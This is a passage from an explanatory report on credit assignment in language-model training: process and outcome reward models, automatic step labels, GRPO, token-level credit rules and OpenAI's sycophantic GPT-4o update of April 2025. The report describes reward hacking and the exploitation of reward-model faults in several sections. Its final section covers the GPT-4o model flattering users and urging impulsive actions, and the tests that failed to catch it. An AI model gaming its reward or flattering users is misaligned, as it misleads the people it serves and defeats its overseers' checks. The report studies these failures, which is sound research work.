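| Practice, keeping solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
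| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone led to almost as many right answers as imitating full solutions. It also required much less training text, since a final answer is one to four tokens long and a full solution is hundreds. But it produced far more faulty reasoning.

The two reward models did about equally well. The reasoning errors of 4.4% and 3.5% are too close to tell apart, because each could be below 1% or above 6% depending on whether one rater or both had to object. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect spotting a bad step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.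 In other tasks, bad behaviour such as manipulating users may improve the measured outcome.

### 800,000 step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-level questions. Raters marked steps as good, neutral or bad, and the training labels stopped at the first bad step. Process labels therefore add information to outcome labels only when a solution is incorrect, by showing where the first mistake occurred.

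The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16.

The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process reward model's top choice was right for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

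However, the two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome model had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues could not afford enough human labels for a controlled test, so they used their large process reward model as a simulated rater for smaller models. When the smaller models learned from identical solutions, process labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to easier credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking the first error gives a model much more information than only marking the solution wrong.

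The researchers also tried to avoid wasting labels on obviously bad solutions. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions sent for labelling, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions that the model rated most convincing, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the remaining solutions. Each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions, as estimated with the simulated rater. Retraining the small model during labelling should have helped further, but it made the process unstable, and the researchers could not find out why.

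In all these tests, the reward model was used only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. OpenAI nevertheless argued in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that rewarding steps during training teaches a model to reason in ways that people endorse.

The results of both experiments no longer reflect what models can do. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a model with a tenth as many parameters as Uesato's. Taking a majority vote over eight attempts, it answered 96.7% of GSM8K problems and 87.1% of MATH problems correctly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still trains on a fifth of the human-labelled PRM800K dataset, combined with cheaper outcome labels.

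### Finishing a solution many times

Human step labels are expensive, and fewer people can supply them as the problems get harder. The main automatic substitute needs only the correct final answer to each problem. A program cuts off a solution after a given step, has a language model finish it several times from there, and counts how many completions reach that answer. This is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity from random trials. If 6 of 8 completions succeed from before a step and 2 of 8 from after it, the success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step gets a credit of −0.5.

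The table shows an invented solution to a problem that the model solves in 4 of 8 attempts from the start.

| Step | Person's label | Successes afterwards | Any success? | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | right | 4 of 8 | yes | 0 |
| 2. Finds a useful equation | right | 6 of 8 | yes | +0.25 |
| 3. Drops a minus sign | wrong | 2 of 8 | yes | −0.5 |
| 4. Solves the faulty equation | none | 2 of 8 | yes | 0 |
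| 5. Gives a wrong answer | none | 0 of 8 | no | −0.25 |

Math-Shepherd, by Wang and colleagues, defines a good step as one that can still lead to the right answer. Its "soft" label is the fraction of continuations from that step that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them do. The paper mostly uses hard labels, which fit easily into ordinary language-model training. In the invented solution, some continuations recover from the dropped minus sign, so the hard label marks that step as good and only the final step as bad.

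They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight continuations per step. They also labelled 160 steps by hand, and hard labels from a larger model, using four continuations per step, agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. Using more continuations made the hard labels less accurate, because even a bad step sometimes leads to a right answer if the model tries often enough.

A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from 256 attempts by a 70-billion-parameter model on 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model. When it supplied rewards during training, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for outcome rewards. The automatic labels also did better than PRM800K's human labels in these tests. This does not show that Monte Carlo labels are better than human ones, because PRM800K's labels are for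 solutions written by GPT-4, which differed from the ones being judged, and the automatic dataset was four times as large.

The method replaces human time with computation, and a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this computation by searching for the first mistake. If any continuation from the middle of a wrong solution reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half; otherwise it moves to the first. A 16-step solution then needs checks at about four points instead of 16. This search-based method produced more than 1.5 million step labels.

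In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used the change in success rate as credit. They modified PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a separate network to estimate V. On mathematics problems, they found that this network was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. VinePPO instead estimates V by feeding the text so far back into the model being trained, sampling several endings and averaging their rewards. The change in that average over a step is the step's estimated advantage, which every token in the step receives.

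The estimate is unbiased with any number of continuations, but it is noisy with only a few. Most steps had an advantage close to 0, much like the corridor in the key task. On GSM8K and MATH, VinePPO matched the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time, even though each round of training usually took longer.

VinePPO also avoids using success rates directly as rewards, which would let a model collect more reward by adding harmless sentences. Under VinePPO, a sentence that does not change the chance of success gets no credit. Zhang's 2026 survey describes another remedy, PURE, which sets the value of a position to the lowest step score still to come instead of the sum of those scores. Ten good steps then count for no more than five, and filler cannot make up for an error.

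### How automatic labels compare with human ones

A language model can also read a solution and judge each step directly. Zhang and colleagues compared such labels with Monte Carlo and human labels by training the same kind of reward model on each. They tested the reward models on finding the first mistake, if any, in a solution (ProcessBench) and on choosing the best of eight answers. The ProcessBench F1 score balances accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes.

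| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first mistake, all problems (F1) | Finding the first mistake, Omni-MATH (F1) | Best of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding mistakes, despite the smaller dataset. They also held up best on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, although the human raters had labelled only solutions to MATH problems. On the second test, however, the ranking reversed, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, beating all three.

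The second test counts only final answers, which explains much of the reversal. People who checked solutions with correct answers found faulty steps in many of them, especially on harder problems. A reward model that correctly rejects such a solution loses a point. Several earlier reward models had also drifted towards judging the answer instead of the reasoning, and gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

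Zhang and colleagues identify a more basic problem with Monte Carlo labels, which is that they measure a step's value (the model's success rate when continuing from it) rather than its correctness. A correct step can have a low success rate because the model can't finish the problem, and a wrong step can have a high one because the model often repairs the error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) found that these labels depend strongly on which model writes the continuations, and more so as solutions get longer. Sampling more continuations would make the success rate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure whether the step is correct.

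Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping only the samples on which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge placed the first mistake at the same step. A reward model trained on these samples, about 40% of the data, found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter reward model built with this filter reached an F1 score of 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87.9 just by reading the solutions, so by early 2025 a reasoning model could already find mistakes better than reward models trained on human labels. These tests compared only trained models, so they do not show that o1-mini was better than a careful human rater.

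Later methods mostly aim to reduce labelling effort or make the labels more accurate. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used a reasoning model to judge only the solutions for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. This raised the ProcessBench score to 75.0 with about 6% of the usual labelling effort. *StepWiser* (2025) trains the judge itself by reinforcement learning, using step labels derived from verified final answers. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a symbolic prover to construct flawed solutions, so the position of the first error is known without a search.

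*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) labels each step by how confidently a model made of many specialist networks chooses which of them to use. A model can choose confidently and still get the step wrong, so this score measures something different from correctness.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Much of the training of reasoning models has nevertheless moved away from step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an influential case, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran its code against prepared tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Neither a person nor a reward model judged the reasoning.

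Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers, far more than people could have checked line by line. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of the DeepSeek report explained why the team had abandoned process reward models. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the model finds ways to score highly without reasoning better. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have taken more computation and complicated training.

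"Inevitably" may be too strong, since Wang and colleagues had improved a model with such rewards. But their training was much smaller, and even there the reward model fell behind majority voting at choosing the improved model's answers to MATH problems, though it had beaten majority voting on the original model's answers to both GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models trained directly on process rewards can exploit systematic errors in them.

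A simple check on the answer has fewer weaknesses to exploit. *Euston* (2026), a project to stop a model from agreeing with false mathematical claims, gives a reward of 1 if the model's final "True" or "False" is correct and 0 otherwise. No judge reads the text, so flattery can't raise the score. DeepSeek did train its final R1 model on general questions with a reward model of preferences between whole answers, but only for the last 400 steps of the second stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

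**GRPO.** The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It does without the network that estimates V in PPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the credit for answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in the answer receives this credit. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the model writes 16 answers, the credits are as follows.

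| Right answers out of 16 | Credit for each token of a right answer | Credit for each token of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the credits are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias, because it gives larger credits on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

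In the invented five-step example, the model solved the problem half the time, so GRPO would give every token in this failed attempt a credit of −1, including those in the useful equation. This crude method works over many attempts because the equation appears more often in successful ones than in failed ones, so its positive credit eventually outweighs its negative credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the networks meant to supply finer credit were so inaccurate that removing them did little harm. Accurate step credit still helped in their tests, where VinePPO beat GRPO.

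Averaging does not fix faulty reasoning that reliably leads to right answers, as in the mask problem. A reward for the final answer reinforces the nonsense about "2 days in a day" along with the rest of the solution.

### Tasks with dozens of turns

Equal credit becomes a bigger problem when an agent uses tools. In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, agents took about 64 turns per task. GRPO gives a decisive choice of tool the same credit as a routine formatting command. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a single right-or-wrong reward, each action's signal-to-noise ratio is roughly 100 times lower than in a one-turn task. Some agents trained this way fall into an "echo trap", where they repeat themselves because training can't distinguish useful actions from redundant ones.

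Developers still train models with one outcome reward per attempt. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a research agent trained this way with GRPO. A fast language model judges the result and passes doubtful cases to a second model. Because the reward relies on these models' judgment, it is less dependable than a check against a known answer.

Zhang found 56 methods for dividing credit in language-model training, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 31 deal at least partly with agent tasks and 21 with reasoning alone. Some learn a value for each turn, some estimate how much worse the result would be without a given turn, and some have a language model judge, knowing the outcome, which turns mattered. In the 42 papers that Zhang analysed in full, the most common problem was that intermediate actions are hard to check, which 32 methods tried to address. Zhang does not rank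 the methods because the studies use different tasks and computing budgets.

### Trying both actions from the same state

Many of these methods produce a number and call it credit. Zhang asks when such a number measures what an action actually contributed.

Suppose an agent is repairing a website and edits a file at turn 3. To measure how much the edit helped, an experimenter can restore the system to the moment before it, then run the agent several times with the edit and several times with an alternative action, such as restarting the server. If 6 of 8 runs succeed with the edit and 2 of 8 with the restart, the edit's estimated credit relative to the restart is +0.5. Zhang proves that this estimate is unbiased if both sets of runs start from the same state and follow the same rules afterwards, including the agent's later policy, the time limit, the scoring and the treatment of randomness.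 With only eight runs of each, the estimate is still noisy.

The restored state must include everything that could affect the outcome, such as files, logins and stored memory, even if it does not appear in the conversation. Restoring a live website or someone's inbox may be impossible. In a mathematics problem, the text so far contains nearly everything, so VinePPO can restart from any step. Even then, feeding the text back in may not reproduce the model's exact internal state, so Zhang recommends repeating identical runs to see how much the results vary.

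The result also depends on which alternative the edit is compared with. The same edit would earn less credit if compared with a better repair, so a claim about credit needs to specify the alternative.

### What a transcript cannot show

If nobody can restore the state, even an unlimited number of transcripts may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, but the same problem can arise when an agent repairs a server. Suppose the server has a hidden setting that is on half the time. The agent restarts the server when the setting is on and clears the cache when the setting is off. The repair always works, and the transcript does not record the setting.

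| Hidden setting | What the agent did | Result | Other action, case A | Other action, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restarted the server | Fixed | Clearing the cache would fail | Clearing the cache would work |
| Off | Cleared the cache | Fixed | Restarting would work | Restarting would fail |

In case A, restarting always works and clearing the cache works half the time, so the credit for restarting instead of clearing is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. In case B, the success rates are swapped, so the credit is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The transcripts are the same in both cases. Half show a restart, half show a cleared cache, and all end in success, so it is impossible to calculate from them which case is true.

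A person who judges the agent from these transcripts faces the same limit. Reading more carefully or adding more raters does not help. The raters might all agree that restarting was better because it sounds more thorough, and they could all be wrong. They need information from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how these servers work or a test of both actions under the same setting. Recording the setting would not be enough, because this agent never tries both actions under either setting.

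The labels in PRM800K largely avoid this difficulty because raters judge whether each step follows from the ones above it, which they can do without knowing what the model would have written otherwise. A reader of an agent's transcript can likewise judge whether an action was sensible given what the transcript shows, but that judgement does not measure how much the action contributed to the result.

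## Dividing one score among the words of an answer (fine-grained feedback for chat models)

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and a person can judge the steps of the solution. Most requests to a chatbot, such as how to word an apology, have neither a single right answer nor clear steps, so developers ask people to compare whole answers. A rater's choice shows which answer is better, but not which words made it better.

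### How a comparison reaches each word

The usual training pipeline follows the 2017 work on clips. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to give any finished answer a single score. The chat model then answers new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often PPO) adjusts it to score higher. The last token receives the whole score and every earlier token receives 0 (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*). Each token also gets a small penalty if the model has become more likely to write it than it was before this training, which keeps the text fluent.

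PPO divides the credit among the tokens of an answer instead of leaving it all on the last one. Its value model, the network that estimates V, predicts the final score from the text so far. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and the model replies, "Boil it for eight minutes, then cool it in cold water, which doubles its protein." The last phrase is false, but the reward model gives the answer a score of 1. If the value model predicted 0.4 before the answer began, 0.9 after the first phrase and 1.3 after the second, the three phrases get credit of +0.5, +0.4 and 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. The false claim gets negative credit even though the answer scored well.

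As in the key task, an untrained value model that predicts 0 everywhere would leave all the credit on the last step. PPO therefore also gives each token a fading share of the later changes. With gamma at 1,

credit for token t = δ(t) + λ × δ(t + 1) + λ² × δ(t + 2) + …,

where δ is the reward at a step plus the change in predicted value, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With an untrained value model and λ at 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets about 0.6% of the score. At 0.99 it gets about 37%.

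Value models can be poor, as the VinePPO tests on mathematics showed. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) notes in *ARCA* that methods without a value model, such as GRPO, are already competitive, so finer-grained credit assignment has to beat a strong and very simple alternative.

### Marking the faults in an answer

Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to answer factual questions from Wikipedia passages, starting with 1,000 human-written answers. For each of about 2,850 further training questions, a rater then read one of the model's answers and marked any words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any that were false or unsupported by the passages. The rater also noted missing information and wrote a corrected version.

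Two raters rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause was irrelevant, 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was complete. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, one for the relevance of each clause, one for the accuracy of each sentence and one for the completeness of the whole answer. The first two output +1 or −1, and the third outputs a score. The program multiplies these outputs by weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively, and adds each result to the reward at the last token of the text it covers.

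In the paper's illustration, a model answers a question about boiling water at high altitude. Its first sentence wrongly states that water takes longer to boil there, and scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature, and scores 0.3 + 0.5 = +0.8. The answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, which penalizes the correct sentence along with the wrong one.

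In about 6 minutes, a rater could either mark and correct one answer or compare all six pairs among four answers to a question. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Each comparison took about a minute, far longer than the three to five seconds people needed to compare clips of robots and games. The 15 raters had passed a qualification task and could consult a human-written answer, so feedback from ordinary users would probably be less reliable.

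The marks were also easier to learn from. A reward model trained on preferences predicted only 57.2% of raters' choices, where guessing would get 50%. The completeness model got 70.9% of its comparisons right. The accuracy model judged 77.8% of sentences correctly, but about 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, so always predicting "no error" would be right about 68% of the time on similar data.

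People then judged answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on marked faults made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Preference training reduced factual errors but made answers more irrelevant or repetitive than before training. On overall quality, raters preferred the model trained on marked faults in 30.5% of cases and the model trained on preferences in 24.5%. With 200 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

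Because the rewards are separate, removing one also shows what it does. Without the relevance model, answers became about three quarters longer because the chat model copied large parts of the passages. Without the accuracy model, the chat model gave short, direct answers and invented facts. A designer has to choose weights that balance these tendencies, whereas raters who compare whole answers balance them on their own, perhaps differently each time.

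This experiment changed both what raters reported and where the reward went, while a second changed only where the reward went. Wu and colleagues trained a model to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity score. One version received a single reward for the whole text, and the other received a reward after each sentence for how much that sentence had lowered the score. The average toxicity of the most toxic of four texts per prompt was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also lowered toxicity faster. In both experiments, the best λ was 0.99 for the single reward and 0.95 for the finer ones, probably because the finer rewards had to be passed back over fewer words.

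### Dividing the score automatically

Other methods use an ordinary reward model and divide its score without asking people for anything more.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's score among the tokens of an answer in proportion to their attention weights. These weights come from the model's last layer and show how much it draws on each token when it computes the score. The reward model has already calculated them, so the method adds almost no computation.

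*RED* (2024) has the reward model score the answer after every token. Each token's credit is the change in that score, much as in RUDDER.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the score among the parts of an answer using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Each part's share is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. To score an incomplete answer, the method leaves blanks where parts are missing.

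Suppose the reward model gives the first phrase of the egg answer 0.8 alone, the second 0.2 alone, and the two together 1.4. Adding the false claim lowers the score of any version by 0.4, and an empty answer scores 0. Suppose the three phrases get 50%, 20% and 30% of the attention. The full answer's score of 1 then divides as follows.

| Phrase | By attention | By change in score | By Shapley value |
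|---|---|---|---|
| Boil it for eight minutes, | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| then cool it in cold water, | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| which doubles its protein. | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Attention gives the false claim positive credit because the reward model relied on it, even though the claim lowered the score. If the whole answer had scored −1, every phrase would have received negative credit, including the two correct ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

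The other two rules credit the second phrase differently. That phrase, about cooling the egg, adds 0.2 to the score on its own but 0.6 when the boiling instruction is also present. The change in score gives it the full 0.6 because it comes after the boiling instruction. The Shapley value averages the two cases to give it 0.4, and adds the remaining 0.2 to the first phrase's credit.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows quickly, from 8 for three phrases to more than a million for 20. Cao and colleagues therefore divide medium-length answers into phrases and longer ones into sentences, and reduce the number of combinations further by treating distant groups of parts as single blocks. On three kinds of task, including summarising text, they report faster learning and higher final rewards than with attention-based credit or a single reward.

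### Whether the best policy stays the same

All three rules preserve the total, so the best policies stay the same when gamma is 1, as with RUDDER. In *RED*, the changes add up to the score minus the score of the prompt alone, but that prompt score is the same for every answer to the prompt. Chan et al. and Cao et al. both prove that their methods preserve the best policy.

PPO can still learn to prefer a lower-scoring answer, because it credits a token only with rewards that come at or after it, while attention-based rewards for early phrases depend on how the answer ends. Suppose the model has written the two instructions and can either stop or add the false claim. If it stops, the answer scores 1.4, all of which goes to the two instructions. If it adds the claim, the answer scores only 1, but 0.3 of that goes to the claim. PPO counts only the rewards still to come, which are 0.3 for adding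 the claim and 0 for stopping, so it learns to add the claim.

Chan and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that the words so far determine the rest of the answer. This holds only if the model always continues the same text in the same way. In this example, leaving half of the score on the last token would be enough to make stopping the better choice. In Chan and colleagues' own tests, however, the reward rose steadily as they redistributed more of the score.

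*RED*'s rule avoids the problem completely because each credit depends only on the text so far. This gives it the strongest guarantee of the three, but it can work badly in practice. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, explains that reward models learn from finished answers, so their scores for unfinished ones can be inaccurate. For example, an answer that states a myth before refuting it may score badly until it reaches the refutation. The toxicity experiment used the same rule successfully, but that experiment scored whole sentences, and a toxicity detector can judge unfinished text more easily than a reward model can.

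Zhang, who co-wrote *SCAR*, presents it as a solution to this problem. But answers with blanks in them are also unlike the reward model's training data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that having the chat model fill each blank many times and averaging the scores would be better, though this would take far more computation.

### How much of the gain comes from better credit

Chan and colleagues compared their method against giving a single reward and against splitting the reward evenly across all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training.

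| Task | Single reward at the end | Even split | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention clearly helped on film reviews, where the model needed fewer than half as many steps to match the single reward's best result. In dialogue, the even split achieved about 86% of the improvement without any information about which words mattered. Its benefit must come from delivering rewards earlier, which makes the value model's task easier. Faster learning therefore does not show that a method has identified the right words. The even split also kept training stable on longer film reviews, where training with a single reward often broke down.

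### Credit inside the chat model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Like Contrastive Preference Learning, it adjusts the model's own probabilities until they predict which answers raters prefer. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the result contains a credit for every token:

credit = β × log(probability after training / probability before training),

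where β is a constant that the designer sets. If β is 0.1, a token whose probability doubles gets a credit of about +0.07, and one whose probability halves gets about −0.07.

They prove that if the model fits the preferences exactly, this credit is the optimal advantage for a reward that explains the raters' choices, so optimizing the credit or that reward gives the same best policy. With a limited number of comparisons, the credit may be less accurate.

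Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the credits pick out the right words by adding two errors to a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The credits singled out both errors and hardly changed for the other words. This is encouraging, but it is an illustrative example and doesn't measure how often the method succeeds.

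A negative credit also does not necessarily mean that a word is bad. Developers usually start DPO from a model already trained to imitate the preferred answers, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the average credit on those answers must then fall below 0.

Searching for text with a higher total credit helped only up to a point. When the program kept the five most promising continuations at each step, its summaries won 10–15% more often against human-preferred ones, with GPT-4 as the judge. When it kept more, the summaries became extremely long and won less often.

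Many developers reduce the cost of training with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. This may weaken such signals. Lafuente-Mercado argues that weights based on changes in token probabilities can then become almost equal or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens, and proposes instead measuring how much the add-on changes the model's internal state at each token.

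### Sentences first, then words

In *S2T-RLHF* (July 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues question whether finer credit is always better. Raters usually judge claims and sentences, not single words. If the score for an answer is already unreliable, dividing it among hundreds of tokens may add noise.

Their method first replaces each sentence with several alternatives and measures how much the score changes. A formula based on bargaining theory uses these measurements to give each sentence a share, and is designed to keep one strong sentence from receiving nearly all of the score. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

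With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the resulting model won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 36.5%. It beat *SCAR* by less, about 48% to 43%. When the learning rate was high, dividing the score only among tokens made early training less stable than dividing it only among sentences. These results support dividing the score among sentences, but Chen and colleagues used models rather than people as judges.

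Every share is positive, so a false sentence in a good answer still gets some positive credit. The shares add up to the original score, but in practice the method uses them to adjust the strength of each token's update and then limits the result, which the argument about equal totals does not cover.

### What the reward model already believes

None of these automatic methods can correct the reward model. Suppose raters like the claim about protein because it sounds informative, so the reward model adds 0.4 for it instead of subtracting 0.4. The claim's Shapley value will then be +0.4, and the chat model will learn to make such claims faster than it would from a single score. Chan and colleagues warn that better optimisation could lead a model to exploit the reward model's faults more, though they did not see this in their tests. A rater who marks false sentences adds information that the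 score lacks.

There is little evidence that automatic credits match human judgement of an answer's parts, and most of it consists of selected examples, such as the altered job summary. A stronger test would compare the credits with faults that people have marked in many answers. Wu and colleagues have released a suitable dataset.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, published in October, provide better evidence that the position of credit matters. Their method, DATC, uses the reward model's gradient to estimate whether each change that GRPO makes to a token's probability would raise the score. If A is the answer's credit under GRPO, T is its number of tokens and d estimates how much the score would rise if a token became more likely, the token's new credit is

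A × T × exp(A × d / τ) / (sum of exp(A × d / τ) over all tokens).

The number τ controls how concentrated the credit is. In the experiments, each token's credit stayed between 0.25 and 4 times the average.

They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with reference answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% |
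| DATC | 49.6% |
| DATC with its weights shuffled among the tokens | 32.6% |
| Change in score (*RED*) | 13.2% |

Shuffling the weights removed the whole gain, so the gain depended on which tokens received which weights. A version of the model that already followed instructions well improved much less, from 72.8% to 73.7%, which is within the variation between training runs. DATC used 6–9% more GPU time than GRPO.

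Hu and colleagues prove only that each small DATC update should raise the reward model's score more than GRPO's would, under the simplifying assumption that tokens are independent. They do not prove that the best policy stays the same. DATC never reverses the sign of a token's credit, so a false claim in a good answer still becomes more likely, though more slowly. They show four excerpts as evidence about individual words. In one, a bad answer lists rainfall in the Amazon under "Tap water", and the word "water" gets an especially strong penalty.

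*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from October, automates something closer to Wu and colleagues' separate reward models. It is for tasks with several automatic checks. A database query, for example, has to use the right format, run without errors and return the right result. For each check, the method runs the same answer through the model with and without the information behind that check, such as the error message. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get most of that check's credit or blame. When a query named a nonexistent table, most of the penalty for the error fell on the table's name and the columns selected from it.

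With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2% accuracy on database queries, compared with 71.6% when each reward was spread evenly over the answer. The method needs specific information about what each check tests, which a rater's choice between two whole answers does not provide.

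## Approval as a training signal (the GPT-4o update of April 2025)

Wu and colleagues used qualified raters, but ordinary chatbot users can rate an answer with one tap, without checking it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting update within days.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval in unwanted ways. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation.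 On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". It gave a more detailed explanation on May 2. OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals that measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

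Simple arithmetic shows how harmless changes can combine this way. Suppose a user describes a risky business plan. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the flattering answer wins when

0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w > 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w,

which means when w is above one third. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.1. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher. With both, flattery does.

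### Why the checks missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, has experienced staff talk to the model, tests its safety, and tries it on a small number of users. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style.

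The trial with users also looked good, and OpenAI released the model largely because of it. But the trial relied on thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, so it could not serve as an independent check. If users tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in such a trial for the same reason it did well in training.

OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing even when the metrics are good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose among several personalities.

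### How approval turns into credit

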